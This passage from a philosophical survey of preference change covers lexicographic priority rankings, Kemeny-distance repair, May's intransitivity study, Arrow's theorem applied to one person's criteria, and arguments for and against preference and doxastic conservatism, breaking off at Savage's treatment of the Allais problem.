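In Liu's version of the lottery story, the buyer wins ten million dollars and now considers quality most important. She can swap cost and quality, or she can put a second copy of quality at the top of the list. Both changes give the same ranking, because once the copy is on top, the original entry for quality never decides a comparison. So the lottery leads to the same ranking as the friend's advice to go for quality, taken as a radical upgrade.

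By contrast, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic*, Liu showed in 2011 that no operation definable in propositional dynamic logic has the same effect on the ranking as dropping a criterion.

A preference ranking doesn't determine how it should change when someone stops caring about one of the reasons behind it. Suppose one house is within budget but badly built, and another is well built but over budget. One buyer cares only about cost, and a second cares about cost first and then quality. Both prefer the affordable house. If both stop caring about cost, the first buyer becomes indifferent and the second prefers the well-built house. An operation that takes only the ranking and the houses' properties as input can't produce both results, because that input is the same for both buyers.

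An agent who remembers her ranking but has forgotten her reasons can't work out what to prefer when one of those reasons no longer holds. Belief theorists had a similar motive for working with belief bases.

Some changes to a ranking do not correspond to any change in the reasons behind it. Liu asked whether every definable operation on rankings matches some operation on priority graphs, which are priority bases whose criteria need not all be ranked against each other. *Preference and Priorities* studies three kinds of contraction from the theory of repeated belief change and concludes that the answer is no.

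### The smallest edit at each level

Suppose the house buyer, with her original ranking, comes to prefer a house that meets only quality and neighbourhood to one that meets only cost. These are the fifth and fourth kinds in her ranking. She could accommodate the new preference in several ways:

| Edit | Comparisons reversed, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Reverse that comparison alone | 1 |
| Add a top criterion, "meets at least two of the three" | 1 |
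| Add a top criterion, "meets both quality and neighbourhood" | 3 |
| Swap cost and quality | 4 |
| Move cost to the bottom | 6 |

The counts follow from the places in the ranking:

- **Reversing the comparison alone** is possible because the fourth and fifth kinds are neighbours, so no other comparison has to change.
- **"At least two of the three"** picks out the first, second, third and fifth kinds. The first three were already above every kind that fails the new criterion, and the fifth has to pass only the fourth.
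- **"Both quality and neighbourhood"** picks out the first and fifth kinds, so the fifth passes the second, third and fourth.
- **Swapping cost and quality** puts the fifth and sixth kinds above the third and fourth, which makes two times two reversals.
- **Moving cost to the bottom** takes the fifth kind past three others, the sixth past two and the seventh past one.

The first two edits produce the same ranking. The buyer may think she has changed her mind about a single comparison, but no order of her three criteria gives the new ranking. If she keeps them in their old order and explains the change by adding one criterion at the top, it has to be "meets at least two of the three". The fifth kind must meet the new criterion and the fourth must not. The first three kinds must also meet it, because the fifth would rise above any that did not. The sixth, seventh and eighth must not meet it,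 because any that did would rise above the fourth.

So the smallest edit to her comparisons corresponds to adding a new criterion to her reasons that overrides all the others. We can also measure the edits on the priority base, using the pair-count distance. Swapping cost and quality reverses one comparison between criteria, which changes two ordered pairs. The new top criterion adds three ordered pairs, because it ranks above each of the other three. By this measure the swap is the smaller edit, although it reverses four times as many comparisons between houses.

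Adopting an overriding goal looked like a drastic change for the coffee drinker, but the house buyer's overriding criterion alters almost nothing. Even when a new criterion goes at the top of the list, the number of comparisons it reverses depends on how far it already agrees with the existing ranking.

The right level depends on why the buyer changed her mind. If she has won the lottery, swapping cost and quality is the natural edit. The four reversals then come from one change of mind, so counting them separately exaggerates it. If she has visited an affordable house and found that one merit isn't enough, the new criterion describes her change better. If she has no reason, her new preference is intrinsic, and the single reversal may be the whole change.

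The choice also affects what she will prefer later. Suppose she starts to care about gardens and puts them at the bottom of her list of criteria. If her new top criterion was "meets at least two criteria", an affordable house with a garden now passes it, and she prefers that house to a well-built one without a garden in a good neighbourhood. If the criterion concerned only the original three, the affordable house fails it and she has the opposite preference. Her ranking of the eight kinds doesn't show which criterion she has.

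Her 28 comparisons are between kinds of house, so the counts change if several houses are of the same kind, as with the café's coloured cups. If she has changed her mind about only one pair of houses, she needs another property that distinguishes at least one of the two from the others of its kind.

Working with reasons doesn't eliminate ties either. Suppose that with her original ranking, the buyer instead comes to prefer a house that meets only neighbourhood to one that meets only cost. Three rankings are closest to the old one, and each reverses three comparisons. One of the three has a simple reason behind it, a new top criterion of "meets quality or neighbourhood", which puts a house whose only merit is its price below any house that meets either. If she only wants to reorder her three criteria, two orders are equally close to the old one. One puts neighbourhood first, then cost, then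 quality, and the other puts quality first, then neighbourhood, then cost. Each reverses two of the three comparisons between criteria and six of the 28 between houses. To choose, she has to know whether neighbourhood has become more important to her or cost less important, just as the diner had to know whether she had warmed to Chinese food or tired of Afghan food.

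## Cycles that come from several criteria

The house buyer can't end up with a cycle, because she applies her criteria in order of importance. An agent who counts her criteria equally and prefers whichever option does better on most of them can end up with a cycle, even if she ranks the options consistently by each criterion.

### Choosing a partner

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, tested whether people have such cycles. The mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners:

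| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

Partner x beats y on intelligence and wealth, y beats z on intelligence and looks, and z beats x on looks and wealth. A student who always prefers the partner who is better on two of the three criteria therefore has cyclic preferences.

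The students compared the partners two at a time, and May did not allow ties. Their answers were as follows:

| Preferences | Students |
|---|---|
| x, y, z (the order by intelligence) | 21 |
| x over y, y over z, z over x (a cycle) | 17 |
| y, z, x (the order by looks) | 12 |
| y, x, z | 7 |
| z, y, x | 4 |
| x, z, y | 1 |

Nobody had the opposite cycle, but this proves little, because that cycle requires preferring z to y and 57 of the 62 students preferred y to z. The 17 cycles don't show that these students followed the majority of their criteria either. If every student had answered the three questions independently, with the whole group's frequencies, about 19 would have had this cycle. But those frequencies do fit the majority rule, since in each pair more than half of the students preferred the partner who was better on two criteria.

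May argued that utility theory, which requires transitive preferences, can't represent people's preferences even approximately in many economic situations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) traces the pattern to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it for voters in 1785. If one voter ranks x, y, z, another y, z, x and a third z, x, y, majority voting produces a cycle. Hedden and Nebel (2024) apply voting theory to any concept with several dimensions by treating each dimension as a voter.

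Criteria can produce a cycle even if they never disagree about a pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives an example, due to George Schumm, of someone choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 has a nicer green ball than box 3, and box 3 has a nicer blue ball than box 1. She finds the other two colours equally attractive in each pair, so she prefers box 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Her indifferences are not transitive. By red, for example, she finds box 3 as good as both of the others but prefers box 1 to box 2.

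### Arrow's conditions for one person

The coffee drinker could repair her cycle by giving up a comparison. The student with several criteria has to change how she combines them, since nothing is wrong with any of them individually. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which rules for combining voters' rankings meet some modest conditions. For one person's criteria, his conditions are these:

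- **Overall ranking**: the rule always produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- **Unrestricted domain**: the rule works for every combination of complete and transitive rankings by the separate criteria.
- **Pareto principle**: if x is better than y by every criterion, the agent prefers x to y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives**: her preference between x and y depends only on how x compares with y by each criterion.
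- **No dominant criterion**: no single criterion settles every comparison on which it has a strict preference, whatever the others are like. (Arrow called a voter with this power a dictator.)

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five if there are at least three options and a finite number of criteria. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied the theorem to a single decision-maker in a 1986 essay on Goethe's Faust. According to the encyclopedia's *Preferences*, they showed that no rule can meet four plausible conditions, the last four on the list, and always yield a complete and transitive ranking. A person can therefore be consistent by every criterion and still have to choose between an inconsistent overall ranking and an unreasonable way of reaching it.

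### How the proof works

The proof starts with all the criteria and narrows them down to one that dominates. Suppose a student uses May's three criteria and a rule that meets the first four conditions. The partners' qualities can vary because the rule must work for every combination of rankings.

1. **Split the criteria.** Let the order be x, y, z by intelligence, and y, z, x by both looks and wealth. By all three criteria y is better than z, so the student prefers y to z. If she also prefers x to z, she has followed intelligence against the other two criteria. If she doesn't, she holds z at least as good as x, so by transitivity she prefers y to x. She has then followed looks and wealth against intelligence.
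2. **Extend the result to other pairs.** Suppose she followed looks and wealth. Now let the order be y, x, z by both of them, and let x be better than y and z by intelligence. By independence she again prefers y to x. She prefers x to z by the Pareto principle, so she prefers y to z. But nothing here fixes how y compares with z by intelligence. By independence, then, she prefers y to z whenever y is better by looks and wealth. Similar steps cover every other pair.
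3. **Split again.** Let the order be x, y, z by looks, y, z, x by wealth, and z, x, y by intelligence. She prefers y to z, because y is better by looks and wealth. If she prefers x to z, she has followed looks alone. If not, she prefers y to x and has followed wealth alone.

Either way, one criterion overrides both of the others on one pair, and step 2 extends this to every pair. With more than three criteria, the same argument can narrow down the criteria that determine the agent's preferences until one is left.

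The argument uses transitivity and the Pareto principle to link the comparisons, and independence to extend a result from one set of rankings to another.

### What nearest-ranking repair gives up

An agent with several criteria can also choose the ranking with the smallest total Kemeny distance from her rankings by each criterion. This rule always gives her a ranking (with some way of breaking ties), satisfies the Pareto principle and has no dominant criterion, so it must violate independence.

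Suppose she has nine criteria. By five of them the order is x, y, z, and by four it is y, z, x. Then she changes her mind about z on three criteria, moving it from last place to first:

| Order | Criteria before | Criteria after |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 5 | 2 |
| y, z, x | 4 | 4 |
| z, x, y | 0 | 3 |

For each possible overall ranking, we can count the comparisons, across the nine criteria, that it reverses:

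| Overall ranking | Reversed before | Reversed after |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 8 | 14 |
| y, x, z | 9 | 15 |
| y, z, x | 10 | 10 |
| x, z, y | 17 | 17 |
| z, x, y | 18 | 12 |
| z, y, x | 19 | 13 |

Before the change, the ranking x, y, z conflicts with four criteria on x against y and with the same four on x against z, for a total of 8. After it, the ranking conflicts with four on x against y, three on y against z and seven on x against z, for a total of 14. The ranking y, z, x then conflicts with five, three and two, for a total of 10. Rankings with ties do no better in either case.

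So the nearest ranking changes from x, y, z to y, z, x. The agent now prefers y to x, although x is still better than y on the same five criteria and worse on the same four.

After the change, her criteria rank x over y by five to four, y over z by six to three, and z over x by seven to two. These preferences form a cycle, and the repair reverses x over y, which has the narrowest majority. Similarly, the diner reversed her preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi because she had come to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Whenever an agent reverses a comparison only to stay consistent, her preference between two options depends on what she thinks of a third.

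### Independence within one mind

Independence is appealing because the merits of x and y should settle the choice between them. If z becomes unavailable, the agent with nine criteria still prefers y to x, although five of the nine favor x. If she works out the nearest ranking again without z, she prefers x. Both outcomes are uncomfortable, because in the first an absent option influences her preference, and in the second her preference depends on which options she lists. (Arrow's own condition concerns changes in the rankings while the options stay the same, but this rule is sensitive to changes in either.) Independence also saves effort, since without it the lunch regular might have to consider all 23 dishes before he could compare two.

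A common reply, that other options carry information about strength, doesn't help here. The idea is that if z lies between y and x by some criterion, y is probably much better than x by that criterion. But both before and after the change, z lies between y and x by four criteria, and x is immediately above y by the other five, so the agent's preference reversed only because her rankings had to fit together.

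The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if tastes change, we may expect a new ordering but have no reason to demand that it resemble the old one in any particular respect. An agent who believes in minimal change can't fully rely on this objection, because she wants the new ordering to stay close to the old. But in the nine-criteria case, the new ordering does stay close. She must now place z above x, and the rankings closest to x, y, z that do so are y, z, x and z, x, y. The rule chooses one of these. She can therefore value closeness to her old ranking without accepting independence.

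Susan Hurley's objection concerns criteria in particular. Arrow's conditions compare cases that have the same options but different rankings by each criterion, and Hurley argues that no such cases exist for criteria like wealth. Voters can change their minds about a candidate who stays the same, but a partner can't go from richest to poorest without becoming a different option. *Plural identities and preference formation* (Binder 2014), a study of people whose values come from several parts of their identity, draws on Hurley's 1985 article.

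The objection works against some uses of the theorem, but an agent may not know how the options compare. She may learn that z is richer than she thought, so she needs a rule that works whatever she learns. Arrow considered many sets of rankings for a similar reason. According to the encyclopedia's *Arrow's Theorem*, he wanted a procedure that people could choose before knowing everyone's preferences. Unlike a ranking by wealth, a ranking by taste can also change when the options don't, because a person can tire of a face.

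Greaves and Lederman (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, recommend giving up independence in the related problem of combining preferences that compare one person's life with another's.

### Allowing gaps

An agent can keep independence if she lets her overall preferences have gaps. Hajnal Andréka, Mark Ryan and Pierre-Yves Schobbens studied a general **lexicographic rule**, which allows some criteria to take priority over others without requiring a complete order of priority:

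A ≽ B exactly when, for every criterion, A is either at least as good as B by that criterion or strictly better than B by some higher-priority criterion.

If the criteria have a complete order of priority and no gaps, this is the house buyer's rule, and the first criterion dominates. If no criterion has priority, the agent keeps only the preferences that all of them support. She then has no preferences among May's partners, because no partner beats another on all three criteria.

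Suppose instead that intelligence takes priority over wealth, and looks has no priority relative to either. The student prefers y to z, because y is better by intelligence and looks, and intelligence overrides wealth. She has no preference between x and y or between x and z, because looks conflicts with intelligence in both cases. These preferences are coherently extendable, and she avoids the cycle without ranking looks against intelligence.

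Alechina and colleagues report that this is the only kind of rule that meets a set of desirable conditions, and that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because the rankings need not be complete. They also point out that keeping only what all the criteria support may remove more than necessary.

When criteria conflict, leaving a gap is better than treating them as cancelling out, which the encyclopedia's *Preferences* lists among the common methods. Before the change in the nine-criteria example, y was better than z by every criterion, but the criteria disagreed about x and y and about x and z. Treating those disagreements as cancelling out would give y ≻ z, z ∼ x and x ∼ y, the same kind of inconsistency that came from reading the collector's gaps as indifference. With two gaps, the agent has only y ≻ z, which is consistent.

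The criteria may also have gaps, which the lexicographic rule needs a way to handle. In a simpler version, which Binder also describes, the agent moves on to the next criterion whenever the current one gives no preference between two options. Suppose the first criterion only ranks x above y, the second only y above z, and the third only z above x. The simpler version gives her all three preferences, which form a cycle. Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens's rule gives her only x over y, because the first criterion's gaps block the other two preferences.

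The drawback is that a high-priority criterion can determine where the agent has no preference as well as what she prefers. Binder proves that a slight modification of Arrow's conditions leads to this result when the criteria may be incomplete, so that one part of a person's identity determines both. If the criteria are complete and only the overall preference may not be fully transitive, other theorems lead to an **oligarchy**. This is a group of criteria that settles a comparison when all its members agree, and any member can block a preference.

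### Strengths and restrictions

**Strengths** give the rule more information than Arrow allowed. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, but a student may know how much wealth would make up for plain looks. If she gives May's partners three points for first place, two for second and one for third on each criterion, all three get six points. Suppose she scores them by how much she values their qualities:

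| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth | Total | Total if intelligence counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 27 |
| y | 7 | 9 | 1 | 17 | 24 |
| z | 5 | 7 | 9 | 21 | 26 |

Totals can't form a cycle, and the comparison of x and y doesn't depend on z. But z comes first if the criteria count equally, and x comes first if intelligence counts double, so she needs to know how much each criterion matters. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that people assign such weights as they decide, rather than discover them. If so, the weights record her decision and can't justify it.

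**Restricting the admissible patterns** keeps majority rule for criteria that don't conflict too badly. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that majority cycles cannot arise if, among any three options, there is one that never comes first by any criterion, or never second, or never last. For strict rankings, this is because in a majority cycle of x over y, y over z and z over x, more than half of the criteria put x over y and more than half put y over z, so at least one gives the order x, y, z. Likewise, at least one gives y, z, x and one gives z, x, y, so each option comes first, second and last by some criterion, which the condition rules out.

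In the nine-criteria example, z never came first before the change, and the majority had no cycle. Binder proposes a similar restriction for a person's identities. An agent can use such a restriction to see when there will be no cycle, but it doesn't help a student whose criteria already violate it. She could adjust her criteria until they fit together, as people do when they seek reflective equilibrium. This may be sensible for her ranking by looks, but she can't decide that z is poor in order to avoid a cycle.

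### Criteria for revising beliefs

The same difficulty affects AGM theory, from which preference repair came. The theory assumes that the agent has one ranking of her beliefs by entrenchment. Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, objects that people who build reasoning systems rarely have that much information. An agent may have reason to keep a belief because it is more specific, more recent, more probable or from a better authority. These criteria can conflict, and each leaves many beliefs unranked.

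*Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories* (Doyle and Wellman, 1991) gives an example of a conflict between specificity and reliability. A baseball fan wants to estimate the probability that the Mets will win today, at home, with a particular pitcher and batter. The most specific record covers only games that meet all three conditions, but there may be too few of them for a reliable estimate. Records of all home games are more reliable but less specific.

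Doyle treats revision as a choice between possible belief states, and asks for a rule that combines the agent's criteria into one ordering of those states. He adapts Arrow's conditions to criteria with gaps and adds **conflict resolution**, which requires the combined ordering to compare any two states that at least one criterion compares. Doyle and Wellman proved that no rule meets all the conditions when there are more than two states. (As Doyle words it, the condition against a dominant criterion permits a lexicographic rule, because later criteria can break the first one's ties. The theorem needs Arrow's version, which concerns only strict preferences.)

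With at least three criteria, two of Doyle's conditions are already incompatible. His Pareto principle requires the agent to prefer one state to another if some criterion favours the first and none favours the second. Under this principle, three criteria that each compare only one pair of states, as in the example of the simpler lexicographic rule, force a cycle.

Doyle concludes that a universal method of rational belief revision is unlikely to exist, and that the only general way to get a complete ordering may be to construct it by hand, for instance by ranking the criteria. He finds such rankings too rigid. Suppose an agent must give up either one belief or a thousand others, and the one is very slightly more valuable than each of the thousand. If she compares only the most valuable belief on each side, she gives up the thousand.

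Giving up independence leads to what Doyle calls erratic behaviour. In his example, adapted to the swan case, an agent must stop believing that the trapped bird is a Swedish swan. She keeps "it comes from Sweden" and gives up "it is a swan". If she had to stop believing "it is a Swedish swan or it will rain tomorrow", she might keep "it is a swan" instead, though her criteria for the two beliefs are the same in both cases and the weather has nothing to do with the bird.

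A cycle in the combined ordering does more damage. If each of three belief states is worse than another of the three, none is best. Under Doyle's tentative definitions, a contraction then changes nothing, so the agent keeps the belief she was supposed to give up. A revision in the same case leaves her believing every sentence, including contradictions.

An agent can avoid the cycle by accepting only what all her criteria support, but Doyle and Wellman show that this isn't always rational. They describe a hungry donkey that prefers nearby food to distant food and apples to hay, and has to choose between hay nearby and apples further away. If it refuses to choose until the criteria agree, it starves. It doesn't need to prefer one food to the other to avoid this, because eating either is better than eating neither.

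## Why the smallest change might be the right one

Consistency alone gives an agent no reason to keep a repair small. The diner who comes to prefer Chinese food to Afghan can become consistent by reversing one of her other two preferences, but reversing both would make her just as consistent. Theorists who tell her to change as little as possible therefore need a further argument.

### Preference conservatism

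Grüne-Yanoff argues from a **principle of preference conservatism**, which he carries over from the theory of belief:

- **Retention**: if an agent prefers A to B, and this is consistent with her preferences, she is justified in keeping the preference until something defeats it.
- **Defeat**: reasons defeat the preference if her reasons not to hold it are better than her reasons to hold it, or equally good, and its negation is consistent with her preferences.

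He concludes that she should make no unnecessary adjustments, and that her revision should therefore be minimal. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. Alice could drop her preference for apples over bananas in a way that gave up four comparisons, when another way gave up only three. Restoring any one of the four would have brought the preference back, so none of the losses was unnecessary, and the principle gives her no reason to avoid this edit.

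The principle is even less help with a cycle. Each of the coffee drinker's three preferences about sugar is inconsistent with the other two, so none meets the condition for retention. She is justified in keeping her views on cakes and wine, but the principle doesn't determine how many of the three preferences in the cycle she should keep.

The principle protects simple likings only if its clause on defeat requires an actual reason against the preference. Someone who simply likes hock more than claret has no reasons on either side. If having no reasons counts as having equally good reasons, and she is allowed gaps in her preferences, then this liking is already defeated, along with most others like it.

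### Three grounds for keeping preferences

Grüne-Yanoff first argues that smaller changes take less effort, since an agent has to work out each adjustment and then live by it. But finding the smallest change can be the hardest part. If the lunch regular's preferences among his 23 dishes were very inconsistent, he could rank the dishes by price in a minute, whereas finding the ranking closest to his current preferences might take very long. The effort of living by the new ranking is a better reason to stay close to the old preferences, though it favours weighting the changes over counting them.

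The trouble of changing a preference is also an odd kind of reason for having it. Millgram's car salesman wanted useless extras because wanting them was good for business. Similarly, an agent who keeps a preference only because dropping it would be too much trouble has a reason to keep it, but no reason to think that the option she prefers is better.

The second reason for making the smallest change is that preferences preserve the results of past reasoning. Someone who has forgotten why she prefers one option to another can still rely on what she once concluded. This argument protects preferences that came from reasoning, but does little for those that came from hormones or advertising. It also doesn't support counting every comparison. Suppose the lunch regular formed his ranking by judging each dish against the next one down. He made 22 judgements and inferred the other 231 comparisons.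 When he comes to prefer the bottom dish to the top one, 22 rankings are equally close to his old one by pair count. Two of them move only one dish and overturn one judgement, while the other 20 overturn two. But he would also overturn only one judgement if he moved the bottom twelve dishes, in their old order, above the top eleven, and that would reverse 132 comparisons.

Recording preferences without the reasons for them also makes it harder to notice when new information undermines a preference. Someone who has forgotten that she prefers claret to hock because of her doctor's advice won't see that news about how hock affects the stomach bears on her preference.

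The third reason is that preferences must be stable to serve some of their functions. They are part of a person's identity, and people check their long-range plans against them. A violinist who prefers music to law may have built her life on that preference, but nothing in her life depends on which brand of ketchup she prefers. Protecting a person's identity can therefore justify changing many trivial preferences to keep a few important ones. Plans also give a reason to protect the preferences they depend on, and to change them rarely. One large change followed by ten years without any may disturb a person's plans less than a small change every month.

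### Conservatism about beliefs

Philosophers have argued about the corresponding principle for beliefs since the 1970s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* separates three versions:

- **Differential**: a person may keep a hypothesis after learning of a rival that the evidence supports equally well.
- **Perseverance**: a person may go on believing something until she has a special reason to stop.
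- **Generation**: holding a belief gives it some justification.

Gilbert Harman defended the second in *Change in View* (1986). People can't keep track of the evidence for most of their beliefs, so if a belief were justified only while its holder knew her original reasons, very few beliefs would be justified. Grüne-Yanoff makes the same point about preferences in his argument from stored reasoning.

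David Christensen replied in 1994 with two cases. In one, he believes that India has more people than the United States but has forgotten where he learned it. In the other, he flips a coin that lands out of sight and decides to believe that it came up tails. He can cite no grounds for either belief, yet only the first is reasonable. Christensen explains the difference by his background knowledge, which tells him that he must have learned about India from a reliable source but gives him no such assurance about the coin. Hamid Vahid, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, answers that the cases aren't alike, since Christensen has forgotten only his source for the belief about India and never had any evidence about the coin.

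Even if Vahid is right, Christensen's explanation fits many preferences. The lunch regular can't remember why he ranks the seventh dish above the twelfth, but he knows he has eaten both many times. That experience gives him reason to trust the preference, and the mere fact that he has it gives him no further reason.

The encyclopedia lists further objections to the third version. If holding a belief justified it, a person could strengthen the case for a claim just by coming to believe it, and could settle a question on which the evidence is balanced by picking a side. McCain (2008), in *The virtues of epistemic conservatism*, claims his formulation escapes the criticisms of earlier ones. On his formulation, a belief loses its protection if the reasons against it are better, or if they are equally good and its negation fits at least as well with the person's other beliefs. Grüne-Yanoff's definition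 of defeat is similar, but it requires only that the negation be consistent with the agent's other preferences, which makes a preference easier to defeat.

Picking a side is less troubling for preferences than for beliefs. A belief about how a coin landed can be wrong. A walker who picks the left of two equally good paths and comes to prefer it isn't wrong in that way, unless preferences are themselves beliefs about what is better.

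### Rott's two dogmas

Grüne-Yanoff assumes that AGM-style models already respect conservatism, but Rott denies that AGM theory itself does. Belief theorists often say that an agent should change her old beliefs as little as possible and give up the least entrenched ones first. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott argues that AGM theory follows neither maxim.

Against the first maxim, he proves that when a person learns something that contradicts her beliefs, the changes that lead to one possible new belief set never include all the changes that lead to a different one. Suppose the trapped bird turns out not to be white. One revision keeps her belief that it is a swan, and another leaves that open. The second gives up "the bird is white or it is a swan", which she used to believe. The first adds "the bird is a swan but not white", which she didn't believe before, so each revision makes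 a change that the other avoids.

The AGM postulates for revision don't fill this gap either. An agent can satisfy all of them even if it reacts to the black bird by discarding every belief except the new one and its consequences. Haret and Wallner's postulates for returning several rankings place just as few limits on discarding old preferences.

The following story illustrates Rott's example against the second maxim. A woman believes that the bakery is shut and, less firmly, that the baker is well. She infers from the first belief that either the baker is ill or the bakery is shut, and she holds this at least as firmly as the first belief. Then she finds the bakery open. She is certain that it opens only when the baker is well, so she keeps the belief that he is well and gives up the more entrenched belief that either he is ill or the bakery is shut. She is right to do so, although the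 maxim requires the opposite.

The first argument doesn't carry over to preference relations, because a relation contains only pairs of options and no "or" sentences. If the diner reverses all three comparisons, she makes every reversal that either of the closest rankings requires, and one more. Minimal change therefore has a clearer meaning for preferences than for beliefs, provided the agent compares pairs and not all the sentences that follow from them. Rott expressly leaves open whether people ought to be conservative.

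### Keeping valuable things

A different kind of conservatism concerns things in the world. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something of greater value could replace them. People may value a thing for being that particular thing or for its special relation to them, and they may think that some things must be accepted as given. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece on *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains Cohen's essay, points out that the bias has limits. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, replies that someone who wants to maximise value can accept many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value.

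Keeping valuable things is different from keeping one's preferences. A collector who won't exchange her wedding album for a finer one is conservative in Cohen's sense. Someone who loves replacing old things with better ones is not, and Cohen's argument gives her a reason to change her preferences, whereas Grüne-Yanoff's principle would justify her in keeping them.

Whether a person's preference changes can depend on how the options are described. Someone with Cohen's bias might prefer a town's stone bridge to a slightly better steel one if the stone bridge is standing, but prefer the steel one if that is standing. Her preference between the two bridges reverses, though she hasn't changed her mind about anything. If the options are described as keeping the existing bridge and replacing it, she prefers keeping it in both cases.

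One could extend Cohen's argument to preferences by treating some of them as valuable things. The violinist's love of music might qualify, though her taste in ketchup wouldn't. Her love of music would then deserve to survive even if another passion would serve her slightly better. This, too, supports protecting the preferences that matter most rather than minimizing the number of changes.

### The reversal test

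People often favour an option because they already have it. In one survey of Californian electricity customers, about 60 per cent of those with reliable service chose to keep it at its higher price, and about 58 per cent of those with unreliable, cheaper service chose to keep theirs. Fewer than 6 per cent of either group chose the other group's service. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call an inappropriate preference of this kind **status quo bias** and propose a way to detect it. Their test is to ask people who oppose raising human intelligence whether lowering it would be good. Most would oppose that too, which commits them to thinking that the present level is better than any nearby level. They then owe an explanation of why.

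Nebel's (2015) *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* extends the test to preferences in general and stresses that it is fallible. Some reasons for preferring the status quo pass, such as the large transition costs of changing to the metric system, or the trouble a cyclist saves by not having to choose a new route. Critics of status quo bias reject other reasons, such as how long something has existed or how much one has already invested in it. Nebel thinks the bias is sometimes rational, because existing things of value can deserve a preference that mere possibilities don't. He also argues that anyone who thinks reasons come only from a person's own preferences can't plausibly condemn the bias.

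An agent can apply the test to her own preferences if they have strengths. The coffee drinker would pay 4 cents to have one lump instead of two. If she thinks she would be worse off caring either more or less about this, she should be able to explain why 4 cents is the right amount. She may cite the burden of changing. She may also cite her stored reasoning as evidence about what suits her, but if she means that the effort would otherwise go to waste, she is appealing to a sunk cost. The test is less useful for the cycle itself, because she can't keep all three preferences anyway.

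### When two options are alike

The principle of conservatism doesn't always favor the smallest edit, because a reason to change one's view of one option can also be a reason to change one's view of another. Suppose the lunch regular ranks ten curries just above the soup, then decides that he prefers the soup to the lowest of the curries. The smallest edit that makes him consistent reverses only that comparison. But if he changed his mind because the sauce is too salty, and all ten curries have the same sauce, he has the same reason to put the soup above the other nine. That reason defeats his other nine preferences, so conservatism doesn't protect them, and the right edit reverses all ten comparisons.

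Similarity between options matters only if they share the feature that caused the change. If the lowest-ranked curry was bad because the cook burned it that day, the sauce it shares with the other curries is no reason to re-rank them.

In Grüne-Yanoff's case of the two restaurants with a Pakistani chef, the similarity between the restaurants only breaks a tie between smallest changes. With the curries, there is only one smallest change, and it is wrong. Hansson's index doesn't help, because even if the regular loosens all ten curries, the rule selects the ranking with one reversal. He has to enter all ten new preferences himself, or work from his reasons, where a single criterion about the sauce might cover every case.

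Belief theorists face the same conflict between changing little and making sense of the change. *Measuring Change and Coherence in Evaluating Potential Change in View* (Harman, Bienkowski and colleagues, 1987) proposes that, other things being equal, a reasoner should minimise change and maximise explanatory coherence, and tries to measure both by counting. One simple rule allows no more new beliefs than new explanations, but it fails in ordinary cases. If Albert says that Jack is a philosopher, a listener infers that Albert believes it and wants her to know it, which adds two beliefs but only one explanation. The researchers disagreed about whether counting could work or whether some beliefs must weigh more than others.

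### Preferences that deserve no protection

The most serious objection to minimal change is that a bad preference does not become better because someone holds it. Suppose an employer ranks twenty applicants and puts the ten who went to his old school above the ten who didn't. He then reads one application more carefully and comes to prefer the highest-ranked outsider to the lowest-ranked insider. The smallest change swaps those two and leaves the other 99 of his 100 comparisons between insiders and outsiders as they were. If none of those 99 has any merit, he would lose nothing by giving them up. Minimal change still counts each one as a loss, so the more comparisons his prejudice affects, the more it is protected.

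A conservative can answer that defeat covers some of these cases. If the employer sees that a person's school is no reason to hire them, all 99 preferences lose their protection. But he may not see this, and a Humean who thinks his other preferences and beliefs are in order can't say the employer is missing anything.

The better reply drops the claim that holding a preference counts in its favour. For beliefs, the philosopher Abelard Podgorski argued in 2016 that a rational person needn't reconsider a question until she has a special reason to, even if her evidence no longer supports her answer. Applied to preferences, this view makes minimal change a rule about which questions to reopen. The employer's new preference means that his ranking has to change in one place, but consistency gives him no reason to reconsider the rest.

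This reply creates a problem for anyone who also relies on the argument from identity. Podgorski says that one reason to reconsider a belief is that it matters whether the belief is true. By the same standard, an agent should be willing to reconsider the preferences that matter most first. The employer's ranking decides who gets a job, so he has a reason to reconsider all 99 comparisons, even though he could keep them all and be consistent.

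## What people do when shown their inconsistent choices

Economists and psychologists have shown people where their choices conflict and let them choose again. The researchers mostly wanted to know whether the original choices were mistakes, but some of their results also bear on how people repair a conflict.

### Savage's correction

The best-known person to reconsider was a decision theorist. Leonard Savage broke one of his own axioms when he first faced a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage presented it as a lottery with 100 tickets:

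| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Savage preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3, which violates his sure-thing principle. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in gambles 1 and 2, and the same in gambles 3 and 4, so they shouldn't affect either choice. On the first eleven tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4.

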